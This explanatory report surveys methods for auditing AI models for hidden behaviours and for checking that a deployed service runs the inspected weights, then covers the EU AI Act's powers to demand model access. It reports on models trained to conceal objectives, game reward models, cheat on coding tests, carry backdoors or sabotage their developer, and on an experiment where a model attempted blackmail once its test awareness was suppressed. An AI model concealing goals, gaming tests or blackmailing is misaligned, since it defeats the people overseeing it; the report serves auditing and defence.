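A probe is a simple formula that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is in a particular state, such as giving a false answer. To build one, the auditor records activations while the model gives true answers and again while it gives false ones, then averages each set. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 2) for true answers and (3, 1) for false ones. Subtracting the true average from the false one gives the probe, (2, −1). To score a new activation, the auditor multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the probe and adds the results. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores 2 × 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is the cutoff. An activation of (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4, which is above the cutoff, so the auditor counts it as false.

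Simple probes can detect Hubinger's type of sleeper agent, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) treats it as an open question whether such probes would also work on a model that had learned in training to deceive under pressure from testers. Auditors also have to decide what to look for before they build a probe. One built to detect false answers will not show that the model favours a certain politician.

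A sparse autoencoder needs no such guess. It is a small separate network that splits each activation into features, which ideally correspond to ideas a person can recognise. It approximates an activation a as

a ≈ f(1) × d(1) + f(2) × d(2) + …,

where d(i) is a fixed list of numbers for feature i, and f(i) is the strength of that feature, which is zero or more. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate approximation and penalises it for the total strength of the features, so most of them are zero for any given token.

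Suppose there are three features, with lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could use the first two features at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8, or only the third at a strength of 2. Both reproduce the activation exactly, but the second has the lower penalty. The auditor then looks up the passages of text in which the third feature is strongest. If they are all about government regulation, the auditor labels the feature "regulation", though this interpretation may be wrong.

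An auditor who also has the model from before its fine-tuning can compare the two versions, which researchers call model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts and calculated, for each of the five positions:

difference = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before.

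The researchers then translated the difference into words from the model's vocabulary. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions, which exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The translated difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to this model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response included "a cozy cat coffee".

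All three methods need activations, which supervised access can provide if the developer lets the auditor record them. For a closed model, the auditor must also ask the developer for the earlier version.

### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a contest to test whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. One group trained the model and others investigated it.

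The objective concerned reward models, the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues trained their model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to write answers that fit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. A user who asked for a banana bread recipe might find chocolate in it and assume this was a matter of taste.

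*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in an auditing game found the model's hidden objective. The game compared black-box with white-box access. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the results, sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions.

Another technique from the game requires control over the model's input but no access to its internals. The auditor formats the text so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, but an auditor who runs the weights can always do it.

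Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but all four studied the same model. The game shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but it is much too small to show how often they would.

### Reading words the model has not written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) later examined the model from the auditing game with a new tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens). The J-lens translates an activation from the middle of a model into the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

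An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring matrix directly to the middle activation. This works only if the middle layers represent ideas in the same way as the last layer, which they often don't. The J-lens corrects for the difference. If h is the activation and W is the final scoring matrix, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

word scores = W × (J × h).

Each entry in the matrix J is the rate at which one number in the last layer's activation changes as one number in h changes, averaged over a thousand texts. Suppose the last layer represents "recipe" as (1, 0) and "reward" as (0, 1), and h is (1, 0). The logit lens would give "recipe", but if the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 2), the J-lens would give "reward".

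Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ordinary prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?", and applied the J-lens at the point where it began to answer. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words on all three types of prompt they tried. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and they found neither word when they applied the logit lens to the model that had it. But the researchers knew which words to look for. Most of the others on the list were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know the objective might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

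The team also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they asked it for a program to check credit card numbers, the top words in the J-lens as it started its answer included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". On prompts unrelated to programming, the J-lens showed no sign of the problem. An auditor using the J-lens therefore still has to try the right kind of task.

The same study shows how a model's recognition of a test can affect the result. In a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the parts of its activations that corresponded to words like "fake" and "fictional", the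 model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

A tester who saw only the first set of answers would have missed this tendency. It was weak, since the altered model refrained from blackmail in 93% of runs and often gave ethical reasons. But a black-box tester could not have done the experiment, because it involves changing the activations while the model runs.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every harmful plan would appear in the J-lens. A behaviour that training has made automatic might leave no trace there. The lens also works with single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes several tokens to express.

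### Testing the tools on many models

People who know the answer to an auditing game cannot play it again, so researchers have started using automated investigators. Anthropic built one that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that it found seven of ten planted behaviours.

AuditBench is a larger test, for which Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered the user, some favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others were sceptical of proposed AI laws. Further training taught the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. It examined each model 16 times with each tool and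 made ten guesses after each run. The standard for success was generous, since only one of the ten guesses had to be right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which was a black-box tool. With this tool, a second model wrote many different openings, and the model under investigation continued each one as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

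White-box tools did less well. For models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the weaker training against disclosure, five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models given the stronger training, they lowered the average success rate by nearly four percentage points. The worst tool altered activations to make the model more honest. The investigator succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with it, partly because the altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

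A useful tool may not lead the investigator to the correct answer. One group of models criticised AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The investigator noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which identified features related to regulation and criticism of government. Another group cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder also found a relevant feature in this case, on the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

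AuditBench shows that reading activations is no substitute for asking a model many different questions, but it doesn't show that auditors can do without the weights. Having a model continue plain text outside the chat format requires full control over the input, which customers often lack but auditors always have when they run the weights themselves. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also a small model from 2025, and a better one might learn more from the same evidence.

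The way a model learned its behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure. Nobody knows which type is closer to a model in which a developer might want to hide something.

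### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Before-and-after comparison has produced some of the highest success rates. Minder and colleagues tested their method on 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. An automated investigator that had the comparison results and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An investigator without the comparison results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both did worse on the details, with the first earning a high grade on 30% of the models and the second on 1%.

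But these figures probably overstate what the method could do with a commercial model. The traces seem to come from repeated training on a single subject. When the team mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the investigators could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Broad training to turn a model into a chatbot left few traces or none. Commercial developers train on a wide range of material, so a planted behaviour might be a small part of a large change.

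More elaborate comparisons haven't clearly done better. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns one set of features for both versions of a model and identifies those that changed. The method found features that caused the new behaviour in ten test models. It did better than earlier methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only matched methods that don't use them.

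An auditor can also compare the two versions' outputs without looking inside either. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a way to look for tokens that score higher on ordinary text after fine-tuning. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method requires the logits of both versions, which a developer could supply through an API.

Such comparisons can reveal a behaviour only if it affects the texts the auditor uses. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods on a model that assumed its user was a woman. Both methods missed the assumption, which rarely showed in the model's answers to the 1,000 test prompts. They also found real differences between the versions, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning.

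Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the weights themselves. In each layer, they take the matrices that write results into the model's activations and subtract the original version from the fine-tuned one. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the difference into parts in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is the pattern of internal activity that sets off the change, u is what the change adds to the activations, and σ is its strength. The team translated the four largest u's from each matrix into words. If fine-tuning had taught a model to bring up whales after a secret trigger, "whale" should appear near the top of the resulting words.

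With a refined version of the J-lens as the translator, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the top ten in 11 of 12 tests, which used five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model. The auditor has to run only the original model, to prepare the lens, and not the suspect one, so this is about as close as static inspection comes to finding a hidden behaviour. But the score depends on already knowing the right word. A real auditor would get long lists of words and have to decide which were suspicious.

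The team also trained control models that had seen the same prompts, including the trigger, but had learned to answer them normally. These controls showed that two apparent discoveries were false. In one case, a method ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, so it had detected an unusual string in the training data, not a backdoor. An auditor who skipped such controls might accuse an innocent developer. An auditor could also miss a real backdoor, because every method failed on some backdoor or on some model the team had built to evade it.

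An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by fine-tuning the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) treats how quickly a model learns a behaviour as a sign of whether the model already had it. The method trains only a fraction of the parameters, and its reliability depends heavily on the size of that fraction.

### Artificial secrets and training data

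Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning an existing model, often in a few hours and with a single purpose. A harmful objective that emerged gradually during a developer's normal training might be spread more widely through the model and harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation of AuditBench. A before-and-after comparison also works only if the earlier version lacked the behaviour, because it cannot find one that both versions share.

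*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. A person working with an automated investigator identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and correctly cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the trial is a useful check that the audit works on easy cases.

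Part of the success also comes from information about the training data. One group of models in AuditBench gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator caught this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two types of model, using a tool that makes the model write the user's messages. The invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, as the users in the training conversations had. Minder's comparison works similarly, because the exaggerated answers resemble the fine-tuning text. In both cases the auditor is roughly reconstructing the training data, and would learn more from the data itself.

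Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations. Five black-box techniques failed to find it in any of 1,800 attempts on the main set of models, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. Once the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model.

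Checking the training data was more effective. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. It identified some of the harmful ones even in a dataset where they made up only about 3%, or about three per sample, although it raised more false alarms there. The study didn't test white-box methods, which might have worked as well. Still, a regulator that can demand the weights and the fine-tuning data should ask for both, and should probably read the data first.

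### How far a clean result should reassure

A clean result should lower an auditor's suspicion by an amount that depends on how often the method works. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that detects 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

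With a detection rate of 22%, about the average for the hardest models in AuditBench, it falls only to 8%. Both rates come from artificial behaviours, and the true rate could be lower for a developer with something to hide. Running several methods helps, but less than it would if they failed independently, because a behaviour that is hard to find with one method may be hard to find with the others.

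More effort does not always reveal whether a model is hiding behaviour. In the trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team spent 40 person-hours on five models. It found obviously deliberate errors in one model's answers but could not consistently reproduce some of its results. Theoretical results also show that some behaviours can be planted so that no practical inspection of the weights would find them. A public auditor can therefore report which methods it used, which behaviours it looked for and how often those methods succeed on known cases, but it cannot certify that a model has no hidden behaviour.

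## Whether the inspected file is the model the public uses

An auditor may inspect one version of a model while the public uses another. Comparing the two would be simple if the auditor could see what the developer's servers had loaded, but an outsider normally sees only the service's answers. Statistical tests on those answers can catch many substitutions for less than a dollar each. They are much less effective against small changes or a provider trying to avoid detection.

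### How a service differs from its weight file

A developer can change a service's system prompt, filters or tools without altering the weight file. The developer also decides how the software picks tokens. The software divides the logits by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of about 67% at a temperature of 1 and about 87% at 0.5.

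One product name may also cover several models, and software sends each question to one of them. (Researchers also call this routing, but it is unrelated to the router inside a mixture-of-experts model.) Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain that a provider may route questions this way to save money, or because the requested model is busy and a variant with different fine-tuning is available. Some users would then get a model the auditor had never seen.

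Providers also serve compressed copies to save on chips, as Z.ai appeared to do with GLM-5.2.

Updates can make an inspection outdated within weeks. Mistral Large 4 improved so much between its preview and its release that an audit of the preview would have understated what the released model could do.

### What a hash proves

A hash is a short code computed from all the bits in a file. SHA-256, a standard method, gives a 256-bit hash however large the file is, and no one has found two different files with the same one. An auditor can record the hash of the inspected file, without keeping the weights, and later compare it with the hash of a file on the developer's server. If the two hashes match, the files are identical.

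A regulator can conclude much less from two different hashes than from two matching ones. Rounding every weight to 8 bits changes the hash completely, and so does adding one word to a safetensors file's metadata. Cai and colleagues compared several models with their 8-bit versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, 8-bit | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, 8-bit |
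|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2% | 82.0% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9% | 71.9% | 81.8% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 61.6% |

Compression hardly changed the large models but may do more harm to small ones, since Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a harder mathematics test. An auditor therefore can't tell from an unfamiliar hash whether the change matters. The best response is to ask for the developer's conversion program, run it on the inspected file, and check whether the output's hash matches the unfamiliar one.

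Even if the hashes match, the public model may behave differently from the inspected one. Cai and colleagues gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt stating that they were Llama, made by Meta. The models generally claimed to be Llama, though some occasionally named their real developer. The prompt did not change their weights, so their hashes stayed the same. An auditor should therefore record the system prompt, filters and temperature along with the hash.

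A developer could also show the auditor the right file and run a different one for the public. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but the auditor needs other evidence that the public service runs that file.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain has faced this problem with telecoms equipment. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined the source code of Huawei's products for flaws. From 2014, an oversight board chaired by a senior British cyber security official supervised the centre.

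Network equipment doesn't run source code directly. A program called a compiler first turns the code into a binary, a file of instructions for the machine. To confirm that they had examined the right code, the inspectors had to compile it themselves and get a binary equivalent to the one in use. They first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had sent them only part of the code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. The board's conclusions changed over the following years:

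- **2017:** In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, the board still concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated".
- **July 2018:** The board's *Annual Report 2018* offered "only limited assurance". Huawei had now delivered the full code, but its build process could not reliably produce the same binary twice. Tech Monitor quotes the board's explanation, a lack of "end-to-end traceability" from the source code to the software in use.
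- **March 2019:** The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that it was "not possible to be confident" that the centre had examined the code behind the software in British networks. Engineers had made one product's build repeatable, but no British operator could deploy that version.
- **September 2020:** The centre had verified eight builds. The board called this "a bespoke project" because Huawei's normal process still did not produce matching binaries, and it doubted that the improvement would last.
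- **June 2021:** The *Annual Report 2021* again gave a figure of eight builds, in line with expectations. Huawei had promised to extend the work to all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

By then, the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The immediate reason was a change in American sanctions, which officials expected to make new Huawei products harder to assess.

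The board did not accuse Huawei of swapping the code. Officials blamed the defects on poor engineering and said they did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. The inspections were useful even without a confirmed match, since the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 alone. But verifying eight builds took about eight years, even with a permanent staff and a company that mostly cooperated.

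Comparing the inspected file with the deployed one should be easier for an AI model than for Huawei's software, because developers don't compile weights. A server can load exactly the file that the auditor inspected, and a hash is enough to compare the two. Getting access to the deployed file is harder, because an AI developer's servers stay under the developer's control, whereas British operators had Huawei's equipment in their own networks and could look at the software on it.

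### Comparing answers

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can run it and compare its answers with those from the service the public uses. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ even when the model is the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore tests whether the two sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

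They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the trusted copy and the service is then:

distance = average similarity within the copy's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two.

Suppose the answer is a single token, and the trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service answers "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the service used the same model and settings, the distance would be zero, apart from chance. The auditor then works out how often two samples from the trusted copy alone would be this far apart.

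Gao and colleagues tried the test on five Llama and Mistral models. They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed models and models with watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-made). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

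The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 steps, even though the test prompts had nothing to do with code. It always detected a switch to another developer's model. It was less reliable for switches within the Llama family, detecting 75% of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

The team then used the test on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 of them as different from the weights that Meta had published. All of Perplexity's services failed, and one was about as far from Meta's Llama 3 8B as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI. The team disclosed this and said that no provider had seen the research before publication.)

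A test can fail even when the provider used the right weights, because an undisclosed system prompt or a different temperature would also change the answers. An auditor therefore has to copy the service's settings before running the comparison, and a closed model's developer would have to supply them.

### Providers that try to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues found that when a dishonest provider sent only 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Gao's test flagged the substitution at about the rate expected by chance. On smaller models, the test detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, even when the provider used it for every request. That is far below Gao's median detection rate of 77.4%, which covers several kinds of alteration, some easier to detect.

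Model size seems to greatly affect how well such tests work. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a different test on answers that Gao and colleagues had published. The test separated the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B from the original almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), but did no better than guessing on Llama 3 8B (AUC 0.45). This is somewhat reassuring for regulators, who are likely to be concerned mainly with large models.

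A provider might also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. Well-known benchmarks are easy to recognise, as is the question "What model are you?" *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes everyday questions with one-token answers instead, because a provider would struggle to tell them apart from normal traffic. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that also estimates what share of requests a provider diverts to another model.

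Passing such a test is limited evidence of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's method to "shadow APIs", which claim to offer well-known models through unofficial channels. Answers from one seller's GPT-5 differed detectably from those of OpenAI's service on mathematics and science questions. But the researchers warn against treating a pass as certification, since the test covers only the questions the auditor asked.

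Most of this research concerns companies that host or resell other developers' models and can earn more by substituting a cheaper one. The developer of a closed model may have less reason to do this to its customers, but more reason to show a regulator a safer version than the one it sells. Outsiders cannot check for this without a trusted copy of the weights, which is one of the better arguments for giving a regulator access to such a copy.

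### Why identical weights give different answers

Cai and colleagues removed the randomness and compared answers word for word. They had the software always pick the most probable token, which should make the same weights give the same text. On 100 prompts with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If the chip adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many other users' requests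 the server is processing.

These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same probability, a small error can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may be completely different.

Comparing token probabilities avoids this problem, because a small error in a probability stays small. Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest method that relies on software alone, though still not accurate enough to be conclusive. It also requires the provider to share the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

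The comparison can be much more precise if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the provider and the auditor share the random seed, the number that determines the software's "random" choices. The auditor then reruns each answer on a trusted copy, and almost every token should match if the models are the same. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a 4-bit version from the original with an AUC above 0.999. A second version, which compares activations, needed only two tokens. A regulator that can compel cooperation could use either version, and would need far less text than Gao's test, which compares hundreds of answers.

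### Attestation

With attestation, the hardware itself provides evidence of what a server is running. It works in four steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a way to check signatures made with it.
2. The server loads its software into a protected area that its operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware computes a hash of the software, which in turn computes a hash of the weights.
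3. The chip signs a statement that contains these hashes.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash of the weights with that of the inspected file.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a server running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the server produced 943 tokens a second with protection and 971 without, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. A leading model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, so these figures may not apply to it.

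Attestation can defeat the evasions that work against output tests, but only if the provider adopts it. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and examine the software in the protected area, since that software could be written to report a false hash. Cai and colleagues therefore want it to be open source. The signed statement also covers only one server. A developer could run an attested server for the auditor and different ones for the public, so users' software should check the signature whenever it connects.

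Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that needs no special chip. The provider proves that an answer came from weights with a certain hash, without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) applies this method to language models one layer at a time and lists regulators among those who could check the proofs. Speed has been the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

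### Testing the live service

An auditor who tests the live service doesn't have to match it to a file. If a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, it can ask the chatbot. The answer reflects the system prompt, the filters, any compression and whichever model handled the question. A test on the weights alone could overstate the risk, because a filter might block the model's dangerous answer, or understate it, because a search tool might supply information the model lacks.

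The auditor should use ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer cannot easily give it special treatment, and should save a few hundred answers on the day of the test. Gao and colleagues point out that a service's earlier answers can serve as the reference, so an auditor can check for changes without the weights. The auditor could repeat the comparison every week at little cost and rerun the full evaluation when the answers shift.

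Live testing cannot replace inspecting the weights when an auditor needs to know which earlier models a model was derived from, or what it could do after fine-tuning. For these questions, the auditor should get both the weight file and the hash of the file the public service is using, and the developer should have to report the new hash whenever it updates the service.

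## Which laws let public bodies demand weights

Among the EU, the United States, Britain and China, only the EU is known to have a law in force that explicitly lets a public body demand model weights. A stronger American bill has been pending in the Senate since September 2025. British and American testers work by agreement with developers, and China relies on a general duty to help regulators.

### The European power

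Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models. To do so, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*). The article doesn't mention weights. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which fills in the details, does mention them and has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

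Article 92 appears to let the Commission ask for weights, because it grants access to "the general-purpose AI model", which consists mostly of weights, and gives source code only as an example. A developer might still argue that the Commission may ask for source code but not for weights, since an implementing regulation cannot add to the powers in the law it implements. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* points out that this one creates no new substantive obligations.

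Article 2 of the regulation lists six kinds of access. Together they would help with most of the questions an auditor might have.

| Access listed in Article 2 | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| APIs | Test what the model can do |
| Internal access | Probably use tools and model versions that only staff can reach (the regulation doesn't define the term) |
| Source code | See how the software uses each tensor |
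| Model weights | Count the parameters and compare the model with others it may derive from |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check that the public service runs the inspected file |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state during use | Record activations, or change them to see how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test |

The list is open-ended. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and may go further. The list omits fine-tuning, which an auditor needs to find out how dangerous a model could become. Since developers' own staff fine-tune models, the Commission could presumably ask for it, and should name it in any decision to avoid a dispute. The list also omits training data and training logs. The Commission would have to request those under Article 91, which covers documents and information.

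The access the Commission requests must suit the aims of its evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding weights if it only wanted to check how a chatbot answers the public, but it would have a much better case if it suspected that a developer had copied another company's model.

Each decision must set a deadline and specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so that a developer could not comply by providing a connection too slow for a long test. The developer must remove any constraint, technical or otherwise, that would materially impede the evaluation. Safety filters could be such a constraint if the Commission wanted to measure what the model can do without them.

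The Commission may also require the developer to turn off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of testing on a developer's servers.

### Whether access means a copy

The regulation refers to "access to model weights" without specifying whether the Commission gets a copy or works under supervision on the developer's machines. Two provisions fit the second reading better. The power to turn off logging would be pointless if the evaluation ran on the Commission's own computers. Employee-level access also suggests work inside the company's systems, because developers do not normally let staff take away copies of a secret model's weights.

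Other provisions could allow the Commission to obtain a copy of the weights. Article 2 lists weights separately from internal access and hosting infrastructure. Article 14 sets rules for sending the Commission documents "or any other information" digitally, with delivery by hand as a last resort. The files would not be too large to send, since the 2.1 TB of Mistral Large 4 would take less than five hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

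On the most plausible reading, the Commission may demand a copy of the weights only if it can explain why supervised access would not be enough. A developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but no court is known to have considered the question.

If the Commission took a copy, Article 78 of the AI Act would require it to protect the data and delete them once it no longer needed them. The regulation extends these duties to outside experts. Neither text sets a specific security standard for storing weights.

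The copy might also end up in the case file. Suppose the Commission compared company A's weights with company B's and then began proceedings against A. Under Article 8, A's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see all the documents in the file without redactions, on terms set by the Commission. If weights count as documents, those experts and lawyers could see B's. The Commission may withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, when disclosure would harm its owner more than it would help the defence, and B's weights ought to qualify. But B would be relying on the Commission's judgment, so an explicit rule that weights never enter the file would be safer.

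The published draft of the regulation already included weights. The types of access listed in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* closely match the final list. In that summary, the decision specifies "technical means, components, and conditions", and the final text adds tools and a time limit. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the broad access powers, while CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, called the safeguards for business secrets disproportionately weak. Under the final rules, a company has only one week to object when the Commission plans to disclose information the company considers confidential.

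### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list or under the EU's procurement rules, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel that advises it on the AI Act.

Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person or firm has information security protocols or access to them. The developer can object in writing if it thinks an expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to maintain adequate confidentiality measures or whose independence comes into serious doubt.

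These rules give the Commission a lot of discretion. An expert who will only query an API needs far less security than one who will handle the weights of a leading model, but the regulation doesn't distinguish between them. The Commission could use its calls for experts to ask for stronger security from anyone who will work on weights.

### From a question to a fine

A demand for weights would normally come fairly late in an investigation:

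1. **Information request.** The Commission asks for documents and explanations under Article 91.
2. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may discuss the developer's internal testing and safeguards with it before requesting access. This step is optional.
3. **Evaluation.** The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and opens an evaluation. It needs one of two grounds: the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating systemic risks, meaning dangers on a large scale from the most capable models.
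4. **Access decision.** The Commission orders access, with its reasons, a deadline and a warning about fines.
5. **Preliminary findings.** If the developer refuses, the Commission can open proceedings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages.
6. **Fine.** Under Article 101, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

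The first ground in step 3 covers any general-purpose model, however small, but requires the Commission to gather information first. The second ground covers only models with systemic risk and doesn't require an earlier information request, so a warning from the scientific panel could lead to a demand for access fairly quickly.

For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A rich developer might still prefer a fine to handing over its most valuable asset. But according to Mondaq, the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings.

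### What the Commission has done so far

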